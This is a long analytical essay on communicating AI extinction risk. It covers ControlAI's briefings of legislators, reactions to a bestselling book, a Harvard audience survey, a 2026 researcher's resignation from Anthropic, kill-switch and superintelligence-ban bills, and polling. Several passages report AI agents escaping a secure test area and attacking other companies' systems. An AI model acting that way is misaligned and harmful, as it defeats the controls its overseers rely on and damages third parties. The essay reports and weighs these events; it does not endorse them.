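García Martínez (2025) describes the first round of briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held another eight meetings with staff alone. She first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others cold and following up persistently. About 80–85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

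García Martínez brought up extinction by quoting the experts' 2023 statement and handing over the list of people who had signed it. She expected that if she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any scientific standing of her own. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were, pointed out the heads of the AI companies, and waited while the lawmaker read the names. Some lawmakers looked surprised or even uncomfortable, and she told them that she had felt the same way. She then explained why the signatories were worried, starting with the fact that engineers grow AI systems from data and don't really understand the result.

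Some lawmakers suspected that the company heads were exaggerating to attract investors. She replied that scientists such as Bengio had given the same warning, that Hinton had left Google to speak out, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. Such sacrifices suggest that the speakers are sincere, which makes them sensible evidence to offer a listener who has no time to check the argument.

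Her method makes it hard to separate the effect of openness from the effect of authority. A lawmaker who has never heard of the statement learns something important from the list of signatories, no matter who presents it. But an advocate who avoids the word "extinction" can't use the list, because the statement they signed is about extinction. So even if lawmakers were persuaded only by the names, she had to be open to show them the list.

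García Martínez did not try to sound certain when she briefed lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she calls confidence in Parliament "cheap and often suspect" because so many people there are trying to influence lawmakers. She recommends saying how sure one is of each claim and admitting when a question falls outside one's expertise. Her meetings therefore provide evidence about how lawmakers respond to someone who raises extinction in a measured voice, but little evidence about how they would react to someone who insisted that everyone will die.

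### What one in three means

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met in that first round later supported the campaign publicly. ControlAI had shown its statement to some MPs and staffers beforehand, and they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. By December 2025 the campaign had more than 100 supporters. In a comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza (2026) and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster.

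This is strong evidence against the prediction that nobody would sign. Soares argued that advocates take their own discomfort as a sign that others will reject the message, but this prediction came from politicians and their staff, who misjudged colleagues they were well placed to understand. That looks a little like pluralistic ignorance, though they may have underestimated how persuasive the briefings would be.

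The figure is much weaker evidence of how the average lawmaker would react. A politician who agrees to spend 45 minutes on the threat from AI is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores five emails about it, and ControlAI has not published how many people it wrote to. According to lgonza, the 125 supporters make up about 9% of all parliamentarians in the United Kingdom. The share of all parliamentarians who would sign after a briefing is presumably higher, since most have never had one, but it could be well below a third.

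ControlAI's success rate later rose to about one in two, according to Miotti (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. lgonza gives a more exact 48.5%. That figure excludes politicians, possibly many, who signed without a meeting or before it had started. If it applied to 160 lawmakers, roughly the number of meetings lgonza mentions, the briefings would account for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come from lawmakers who signed without needing one. This is a rough estimate, because some meetings were with staff and some were second visits, but it suggests that a good part of the later support did not come from the briefings. Some lawmakers had probably seen colleagues sign, and lgonza credits constituents' emails with another five to ten signatures.

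García Martínez thinks colleagues mattered a great deal. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to be first. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues and each new signature took less work. If she is right, the success rate of the early briefings understates their effect, because each person who signed made the idea seem less strange to the next.

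But the totals don't clearly show the acceleration she describes. The campaign gained about 100 supporters in its first year (roughly eight a month), then about 25 in the next five months (five a month). On 30 July 2026, Ahmed still gave the number as "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). The easiest people to persuade may have signed already, and ControlAI's small team had started to spend time on debates and legislation. It is too early to say that support spreads by itself.

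### What the lawmakers signed

The British statement is less blunt than the campaign behind it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* uses the word "extinction" once, in a sentence reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said. It also praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine. Its own warning is only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could honestly sign it, and a Labour MP could sign it as a reminder of the party's earlier promise.

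Some readers will have missed the reference to extinction. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* summarised the campaign as a warning that unregulated superintelligence could threaten national and global security. For someone who wants politicians to say plainly that AI might kill everyone, the 125 signatures on this statement are less valuable than they first appear.

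However, the statement combines a frank account of the danger with a moderate request, which SB 1047 never did. The British campaign suggests that politicians can tolerate the word when it comes with an ordinary request.

Nobody gave a similar group of lawmakers a milder pitch, so we can't tell whether mentioning extinction increased or reduced the number of signatures. If the statement had mentioned only cyberattacks and bioweapons, perhaps half would have signed in the first round, or perhaps hardly any would have, because they hear about those dangers every week.

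The closest evidence to a comparison group is lgonza's comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight others that sought support from British politicians or voters. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly the same as the People's Pledge, which recruited 87 MPs in about a year to support a referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, recruited about 45 a year.

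These figures flatter ControlAI, because the People's Pledge total includes only MPs, whereas ControlAI's also includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5½ years | about 35 |

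That is still a good result for about three advisers working on a subject that few MPs had ever considered. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's support within ten days. The comparison shows that the word "extinction" didn't make the advisers' campaign fail, but the campaigns differed in too many ways to isolate the word's effect.

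### From signing to acting

García Martínez knew that politicians are polite, so she didn't count compliments as success. She looked for actions that required effort or a public commitment from the lawmaker, such as signing a public statement, introducing her to a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. By that standard, some lawmakers took the risk quite seriously. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but lgonza reports that the Commons had not considered it by early May.

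Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A small group of politicians has therefore done much more than listen, but they had not changed the law by mid-2026.

Halfway through a briefing, one lawmaker asked García Martínez, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The lawmaker said they could go home very aware and still not know what to do. García Martínez has since tried to bring up practical steps earlier. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening messages work better when people also hear about something useful they can do.

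Signing can also mean different things to different supporters. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign, openly told Ahmed that superintelligence could pose an existential threat to humanity. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in developing AI and said that success would include "serious and significant investment" in the country's own AI. These views are compatible, because a country can build useful AI without building superintelligence. But advocates who fear a race will notice that one of the campaign's most prominent supporters wants Britain to compete harder in AI.

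### Canada and the United States

ControlAI asks for much more in Canada, where its *Campaign Statement* says the country should negotiate an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Bengio, leads the work there. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its *Superintelligent AI* says that more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign.

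If everyone who signed had a briefing first, about one in four of the lawmakers briefed have signed, compared with one in three during the first round in Britain. The bigger request may have put some lawmakers off. But the Canadian campaign is newer, so those Buteau met early on may not have been able to sign straight away, and he may have met a different sort of politician. Buteau's background is also a reason not to credit the message alone, since a scientist who has worked with Bengio has more authority of his own than a policy adviser does. Even so, about 30 national politicians have publicly asked for a ban on superintelligence, which is far closer to what Soares wants than a reporting law is.

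Canadian committees have also invited ControlAI to give evidence. The Senate of Canada (2026) records that Connor Leahy, who directs the group's American work, appeared before its transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026, alongside a law professor. The invitation shows that the senators were paying attention, though committees also hear from witnesses they disagree with.

There is less evidence from the United States. lgonza reports that ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one person on the job. ControlAI says how many American briefings it has given and that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, but not how many supporters it has in Congress. The messages show that the group can mobilise people who already agree with it. Without signatures or votes,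 it is impossible to tell whether the briefings changed anyone's mind.

### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025. The title refers to extinction and sounds certain, so the book's reception is evidence of how people respond to a much bolder message than the one in García Martínez's briefings.

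In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said he hoped the book would act like the child in "The Emperor's New Clothes" and push the conversation into the mainstream. He said Yudkowsky had written more for policymakers, while he himself had written more for the general public.

Soares gave Hinton as an example of someone who softens what he says in public. Hinton has told world leaders there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, but he has also said that his own estimate is closer to 50% and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. It is often sensible to move towards the views of equally well-informed people who reach very different answers, so lowering the estimate isn't necessarily timid. Leaders would probably learn most from hearing both numbers and the reason for the difference.

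The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, so its blunt title evidently didn't stop people from buying it, though it's hard to say how much the title helped. MIRI had asked its supporters to order copies in advance, which lifts a book's first-week sales, so some of the early buyers already agreed with it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is dense and heavily qualified, also reached one of the newspaper's bestseller lists in 2014, so a book about AI destroying humanity can apparently sell without sounding certain.

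Several reviewers liked the book's writing much more than its conclusions. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found it extremely readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found it clear but thought its conclusions were hard to swallow. Such reviews suggest that plain writing earned the authors some goodwill even from people they didn't persuade. Readers of the reviews would also have learned exactly what the book claims.

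The book's certainty bothered some people who were already worried about AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, takes the danger seriously but didn't think the book's arguments justified such extreme confidence. MacCoun and colleagues would predict roughly this reaction from a knowledgeable listener. But MacAskill's objection didn't make him less worried, so the certainty may have done little harm to the cause.

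Adam Becker, who reviewed the book for *The Atlantic*, thought its authors were earnest but wrong. Soares had argued that listeners can tell when a speaker is holding something back, and Becker evidently didn't think the authors were.

Reviews are a poor guide to what ordinary readers thought, because editors choose reviewers for their knowledge and opinions, and finding fault is part of a reviewer's job. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group of readers before and after they read the book, or given anyone a more cautious version for comparison.

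Six months later, at least some observers thought the conversation had died down. On 24 March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast episode with Soares by recalling the open letters and warnings of a few years earlier. It said that "we moved on" and began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. On this account, people had lost interest before the book appeared, and the book hadn't revived it.

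This is weak evidence. The podcast's producers had a good reason to exaggerate the silence, since it made their guest more interesting. The Lords had debated superintelligence two months earlier, and about 180 people had gone to hear Soares speak at Harvard that same month. But the complaint may well have been true of news coverage. In July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a secure test area and attacked another company, Berger told Ahmed that she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll to find reports of it. A bestseller can get many people's attention for a few weeks, but that isn't enough to make them rank the risk above their other problems.

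### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book's argument. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, in one of the few attempts to measure how a live audience responds to a blunt warning.

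Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate of the risk rose by only about six percentage points, but the median rose from 50% to 70%. Most of the difference arises because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median is the middle answer, so it jumped 20 points when the middle answer fell in the next range up. The mean gives a better idea of how much the audience's estimates changed overall. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%.

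Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before. This was not luck. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of them would have gone up only about once in 17,000 such events. Kestin and Soares express the same point as a likelihood ratio, calculating that the results are 3,734 times as likely if each change had an 83% chance of being upward as they are if the chance was 50%:

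(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

However, this rules out only chance. Politeness towards the speaker would also push answers upwards, and it would produce an equally impressive ratio.

People who left early probably don't explain the result either. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 percentage points to cancel out the rise among the 89 who stayed. That would be strange, since so few of the 89 lowered theirs at all.

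How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been more struck by some of the counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might be better at understanding what people value. A simpler explanation for most of them is that they had already heard the arguments, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence to change their estimates.

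The newcomers matter more for policy, because most of the lawmakers García Martínez met knew about as little as they did. But everyone in the room was there willingly, and even before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event raised this to 96%. Harvard undergraduates would have been a much harder test, since only about 40% of them agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite.

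Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results, and Kestin was on stage with him. To limit the risk of bias, they kept the answers anonymous, discussed the survey's weaknesses at length, and took their main questions from an existing survey of AI researchers and from the 2023 statement, which left them less opportunity to choose favorable wording. They added an assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates, but the same assumption applied before and after the talk, so it can't explain the change.

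The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. No second audience heard a cautious speaker, or heard Soares without anyone challenging him. Kestin's questions may have helped persuade the audience, since research on persuasion has generally found that a message works better when it raises and answers the other side's objections than when it ignores them. Soares may have persuaded people by being blunt, or they may have trusted him because they had watched him respond to a physicist's doubts for half an hour.

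Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the change may not have lasted. The survey also couldn't show whether anyone acted on the risk afterward. The results still give good reason to think that a blunt talk doesn't automatically backfire with a friendly audience, and that the people who know least are the most likely to be moved by it.

### Randomised tests of AI risk messages

A randomised test could avoid most of these problems. Researchers have run several on messages about AI, but none published in 2025 or the first half of 2026 seems to separate the effect of openness or expressed confidence from that of the rest of the message. The table shows how the messages differed in the tests that come closest, and in one message test that compared themes.

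| Test | What differed between the messages | Isolates naming extinction? | Isolates confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Whether the news was about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits | Partly | No |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Which risk the message was about | Partly | No |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Which author's text the experts read | No | No |
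| Hou and colleagues | Whether the text described AI in human terms | No | No |
| Menon and Zhang | When powerful AI would arrive | No | No |

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing the effect of openness, because their texts about extinction and present harms had the same style. But the texts were news items, so there was no speaker who might be hiding a fear or be embarrassed by it. The researchers also didn't test which text would win more support for the same law.

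Their extinction texts strengthened belief in the danger, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people. Naming extinction could therefore convince people without making them keener to act, though this is only a guess because the two studies used different people, texts and questions. A theme that is weak on average may still be the right one for an advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence, since people who are upset about lost jobs might be satisfied with a retraining programme.

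Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. This tested bolder claims rather than greater confidence, since a nearer date makes a forecast more alarming but doesn't make the forecaster surer of it. The dates had little effect on people's worries about their jobs or on which policies they wanted. If that also holds for extinction, advocates who give an early date risk their credibility for very little benefit. However, the experiment was about automation, and people may react differently to a predicted date for extinction.

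The readings for experts, and the articles about AI's dangers in the study by Hou and colleagues, mostly varied what people learned.

ControlAI is unusually well placed to run a better test. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest, but she judges the results by what seems to work. She could instead toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with the experts' statement or by saying, in her own words, that she thinks AI could cause human extinction. Both openings would be honest. ControlAI has already briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. If it had randomly split them into two equal groups, it could reliably have detected a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share who signed.

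## Warnings from inside the AI companies, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog. Many of those views came from people who scrolled past or had already seen the post, but no briefing, book or talk about AI risk had reached an audience of that size. Because Coxon's wording was not randomly assigned, it is hard to tell how much of the warning's effect came from the way he phrased it.

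### What Coxon said and gave up

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, not on safety. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces another post, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Soares had complained about the same habit among policy advocates.

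Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that the whistleblower left after four months, and that employees must stay six months to keep any of their shares. Giving up those shares makes his resignation a costly signal, probably a stronger one than Hinton's departure from Google at 75. But he still held shares in OpenAI, which would lose value if his warning led to a ban and might gain value if it worked as an advertisement for powerful technology.

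His short stay also limits what he could have witnessed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So he was mostly reporting his colleagues' beliefs and his own forecast of how they would behave.

### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction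 (Common Dreams). A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

Their replies mattered because Coxon had made a claim that people could check by asking AI developers whether they think AI might kill everyone. Several developers answered within a day or two.

However, the three colleagues confirmed only the belief, not the danger, and they are not independent witnesses because their company attracts people who already worry about AI. They also can't show what most AI developers think, although more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

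On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. The blogger paddo points out that Coxon had said a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei lost nothing by agreeing. That seems too harsh, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and few companies tell investors that their product could kill them. But agreeing did not commit Amodei to anything, and neither had signing the 2023 statement.

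### Alarm and doubt in Congress

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously".

Ted Cruz's reaction was more surprising. In 2024 he had treated talk of humanity's annihilation as part of a scheme by AI companies to get rules that suited them. Now he called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". One difference is that his old explanation was a poor fit for Coxon, who was not asking for anything on a company's behalf. AI agents had also started breaking into other companies' systems since 2024, which may have affected Cruz more than any resignation.

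Solender also spoke to the top Democrat on a committee, who asked to remain anonymous. "I think he's wrong," this lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. Cautious advocates had warned of exactly this loss of credibility. Yet the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI, and supported a special committee on it because that would spare their own staff from having to learn the subject. Legislators can evidently be unconvinced by a warning and still be willing to back one of the responses to it.

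It is hard to say how many others shared that doubt. Alarmed members had a reason to say so on X, where frightened constituents would see it, but members who thought Coxon was a crank had little to gain by saying so. Even 50 alarmed members would be only about 9% of Congress.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers of Congress, gave no sign that they considered the matter pressing. The House had four working days left before the November elections. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction.

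### Four proposals

| Proposal | Before Coxon resigned | On 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July | Lieu was pressing for it to pass |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September | They said they would introduce it soon |
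| Select committee on AI | No public proposal | Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed one; the House Democrats' leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was undecided |
| Special session of Congress | No public proposal | Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, had asked the Speaker for one; he had given no sign of a broader push on AI |

The two bills with actual content both came before Coxon's posts. The kill-switch bill, H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Its sponsors were responding to the attack by OpenAI's escaped AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu later said that continuing hacks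 were making the bill more urgent (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 6 August 2026).

Sen. Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. His office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" in its definition of superintelligence. The drafters of SB 1047 had kept such language out of their bill two years earlier.

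On the same day as Sanders's announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a more modest bill on voluntary standards for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Coxon therefore gave existing proposals a much bigger audience, but he did not give Congress the idea of legislating.

In September many Democrats spoke of tackling AI in 2027 if they won a majority. They won the midterm elections, but the new Congress does not meet until January, so in early December the select committee still depended on what they would do with their victory. The bills faced a deadline, because any bill the old Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends, and its sponsors will have to start again. Luna's special session was always the proposal most easily overtaken by events, since the House was due back the following week anyway.

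### Polls before and after the resignation

Pollsters rarely asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September, so the autumn's polls generally can't show how the public reacted to the warnings. Many newspapers nevertheless presented them as that reaction.

In the longest series, concern fell after the warnings of 2023, at least for a while. When YouGov (2023) polled Americans on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question on 20 November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a nearly identical question, from a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

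Then come the polls published after Coxon resigned:

| Published in 2026 | Pollster or outlet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | The Express Tribune | About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| 18 September | Politico | Most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity |
| 18 September | CBS News | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people; Americans want to slow development, not stop it |
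| 30 September | Quinnipiac | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" |
| 8 October | AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing "too fast" |

The 36% in 2024 and the 73% in 2026 don't show that concern doubled, because the 2026 question was easier to say yes to. A person can be concerned that AI could *potentially* threaten survival without being concerned that it *will* end the human race.

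The Politico result appeared under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). "Now" is misleading, because 53% had told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Support for regulation was already high too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Gallup poll from the same month in which 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Quinnipiac's comparable figure after the resignation was 86%, though its question was worded differently.

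In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March survey. It found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it described as little changed since March. Coxon's posts, the argument in Congress and most of the big hacking incidents came between the two polls. The small change is evidence against the idea that the warnings made the public more negative about AI in general. It does not prove that the warnings failed, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life.

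In the same poll, 30% said companies should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The results from CBS, in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News), and from AP-NORC, in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), are consistent with this. The typical respondent therefore seems closer to Amodei's "pacing" than to Sanders's ban. People also worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), although Coxon's warning was mainly about the second.

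In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the week of the warnings. That worry may have built up over a summer of AI incidents, so this finding has the same timing problem.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

Among American liberals, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov. Among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%, so they went from slightly more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried.

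Two readings more than three years apart can't show when that happened. Other surveys give some clues:

- In data from October 2025, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, Clearer Thinking found. That measure combined 16 different worries, so it could have hidden a split over extinction.
- Before Coxon resigned, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.
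- From 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

These fit a partisan gap that grew during 2026, perhaps sharply in September. But the questions differ, and the last one also covers risks such as job losses, so the wording may explain part of the increase from 9 points to 24.

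Voters often take cues from politicians they already trust. By the time Coxon spoke, Sanders and Casar were already campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Afterwards, Democrats attacked Republican leaders for doing nothing, and a Republican president said he wasn't worried. A conservative who followed the news could reasonably have concluded that this was a Democratic issue. Some conservatives may also share Cruz's earlier suspicion of the companies' motives.

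Neither explanation is complete. Cruz and Luna were alarmed, and Moran had co-written the kill-switch bill, though he also insisted that "we need AI to flourish". Not all conservatives were friendly to the industry. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had moved to restrict data centers over the summer.

The split means either that blunt speech worked mainly on people who were already inclined to listen, or that something else made liberals more worried. Republicans controlled Congress, so more worry among liberals brought few of the votes that a law needed. *Nature* lost conservatives' trust by endorsing Joe Biden. AI researchers could lose it too, without endorsing anyone, if only one party repeats their warnings.

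### Marketing, distraction and missing evidence

Coxon expected people to suspect an advertisement and wrote in his posts that "this is not a marketing stunt", but people suspected one anyway. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, rather than for safety. They thought Congress could use existing laws instead of panicking.

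Their theory fits chief executives better than it fits Coxon. A company that is short of money might welcome an excuse to spend less, especially if its rivals had to slow down too. But Coxon, a junior researcher who had just given up his shares, would get nothing from that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Sceptics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo replies that anyone who leaves with a message arranges this sort of thing with the press. The timing shows that Coxon wanted attention and had help getting it, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger believes what he wrote.

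Advocates already had an answer to the marketing charge. A cheat sheet from alontorr.es, which draws on ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers, repeats García Martínez's points about Hinton and the employees who gave up shares, and adds that companies seeking investment would play the risks down. That last point is too quick, because a company can impress investors by seeming to own something dangerously powerful. (It may not have worked in September, when AI shares fell.)

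The same sheet gives advocates a much worse reply to listeners who say that experts disagree. The reply is that experts differ over how large and how near the risk is, but that "even the floor is 10%". This is false, since the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, and a well-informed staffer may know it.

By mid-September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in urging a slowdown. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever they really believe, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

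Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on ordinary readers couldn't test whether talk of extinction pushes other harms off a legislature's agenda, but a week of headlines about extinction in September provided a small test. After that week, the only AI-related bill that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor was about data centers. At least in the House, concern about extinction had not displaced the older concern about data centers.

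In October, the science writer Philip Ball questioned why anyone should defer to insiders. He argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had taught people to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else could understand, so journalists now accept their prophecies without asking where they come from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

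Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an authority on the end of the world, but insiders do know their own work well. The head of alignment science is talking about his own job when he says his company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. His 10% figure is a personal estimate, and a listener can reasonably give it much less weight.

Other journalists wanted more evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and she expected him to create more anxiety than change. A friend who covers the arts asked what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini could find no answer in Coxon's posts. A British lawmaker had asked García Martínez much the same thing. But Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, because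 other researchers might feel able to speak up without documents if Coxon could.

### Warnings as evidence in court

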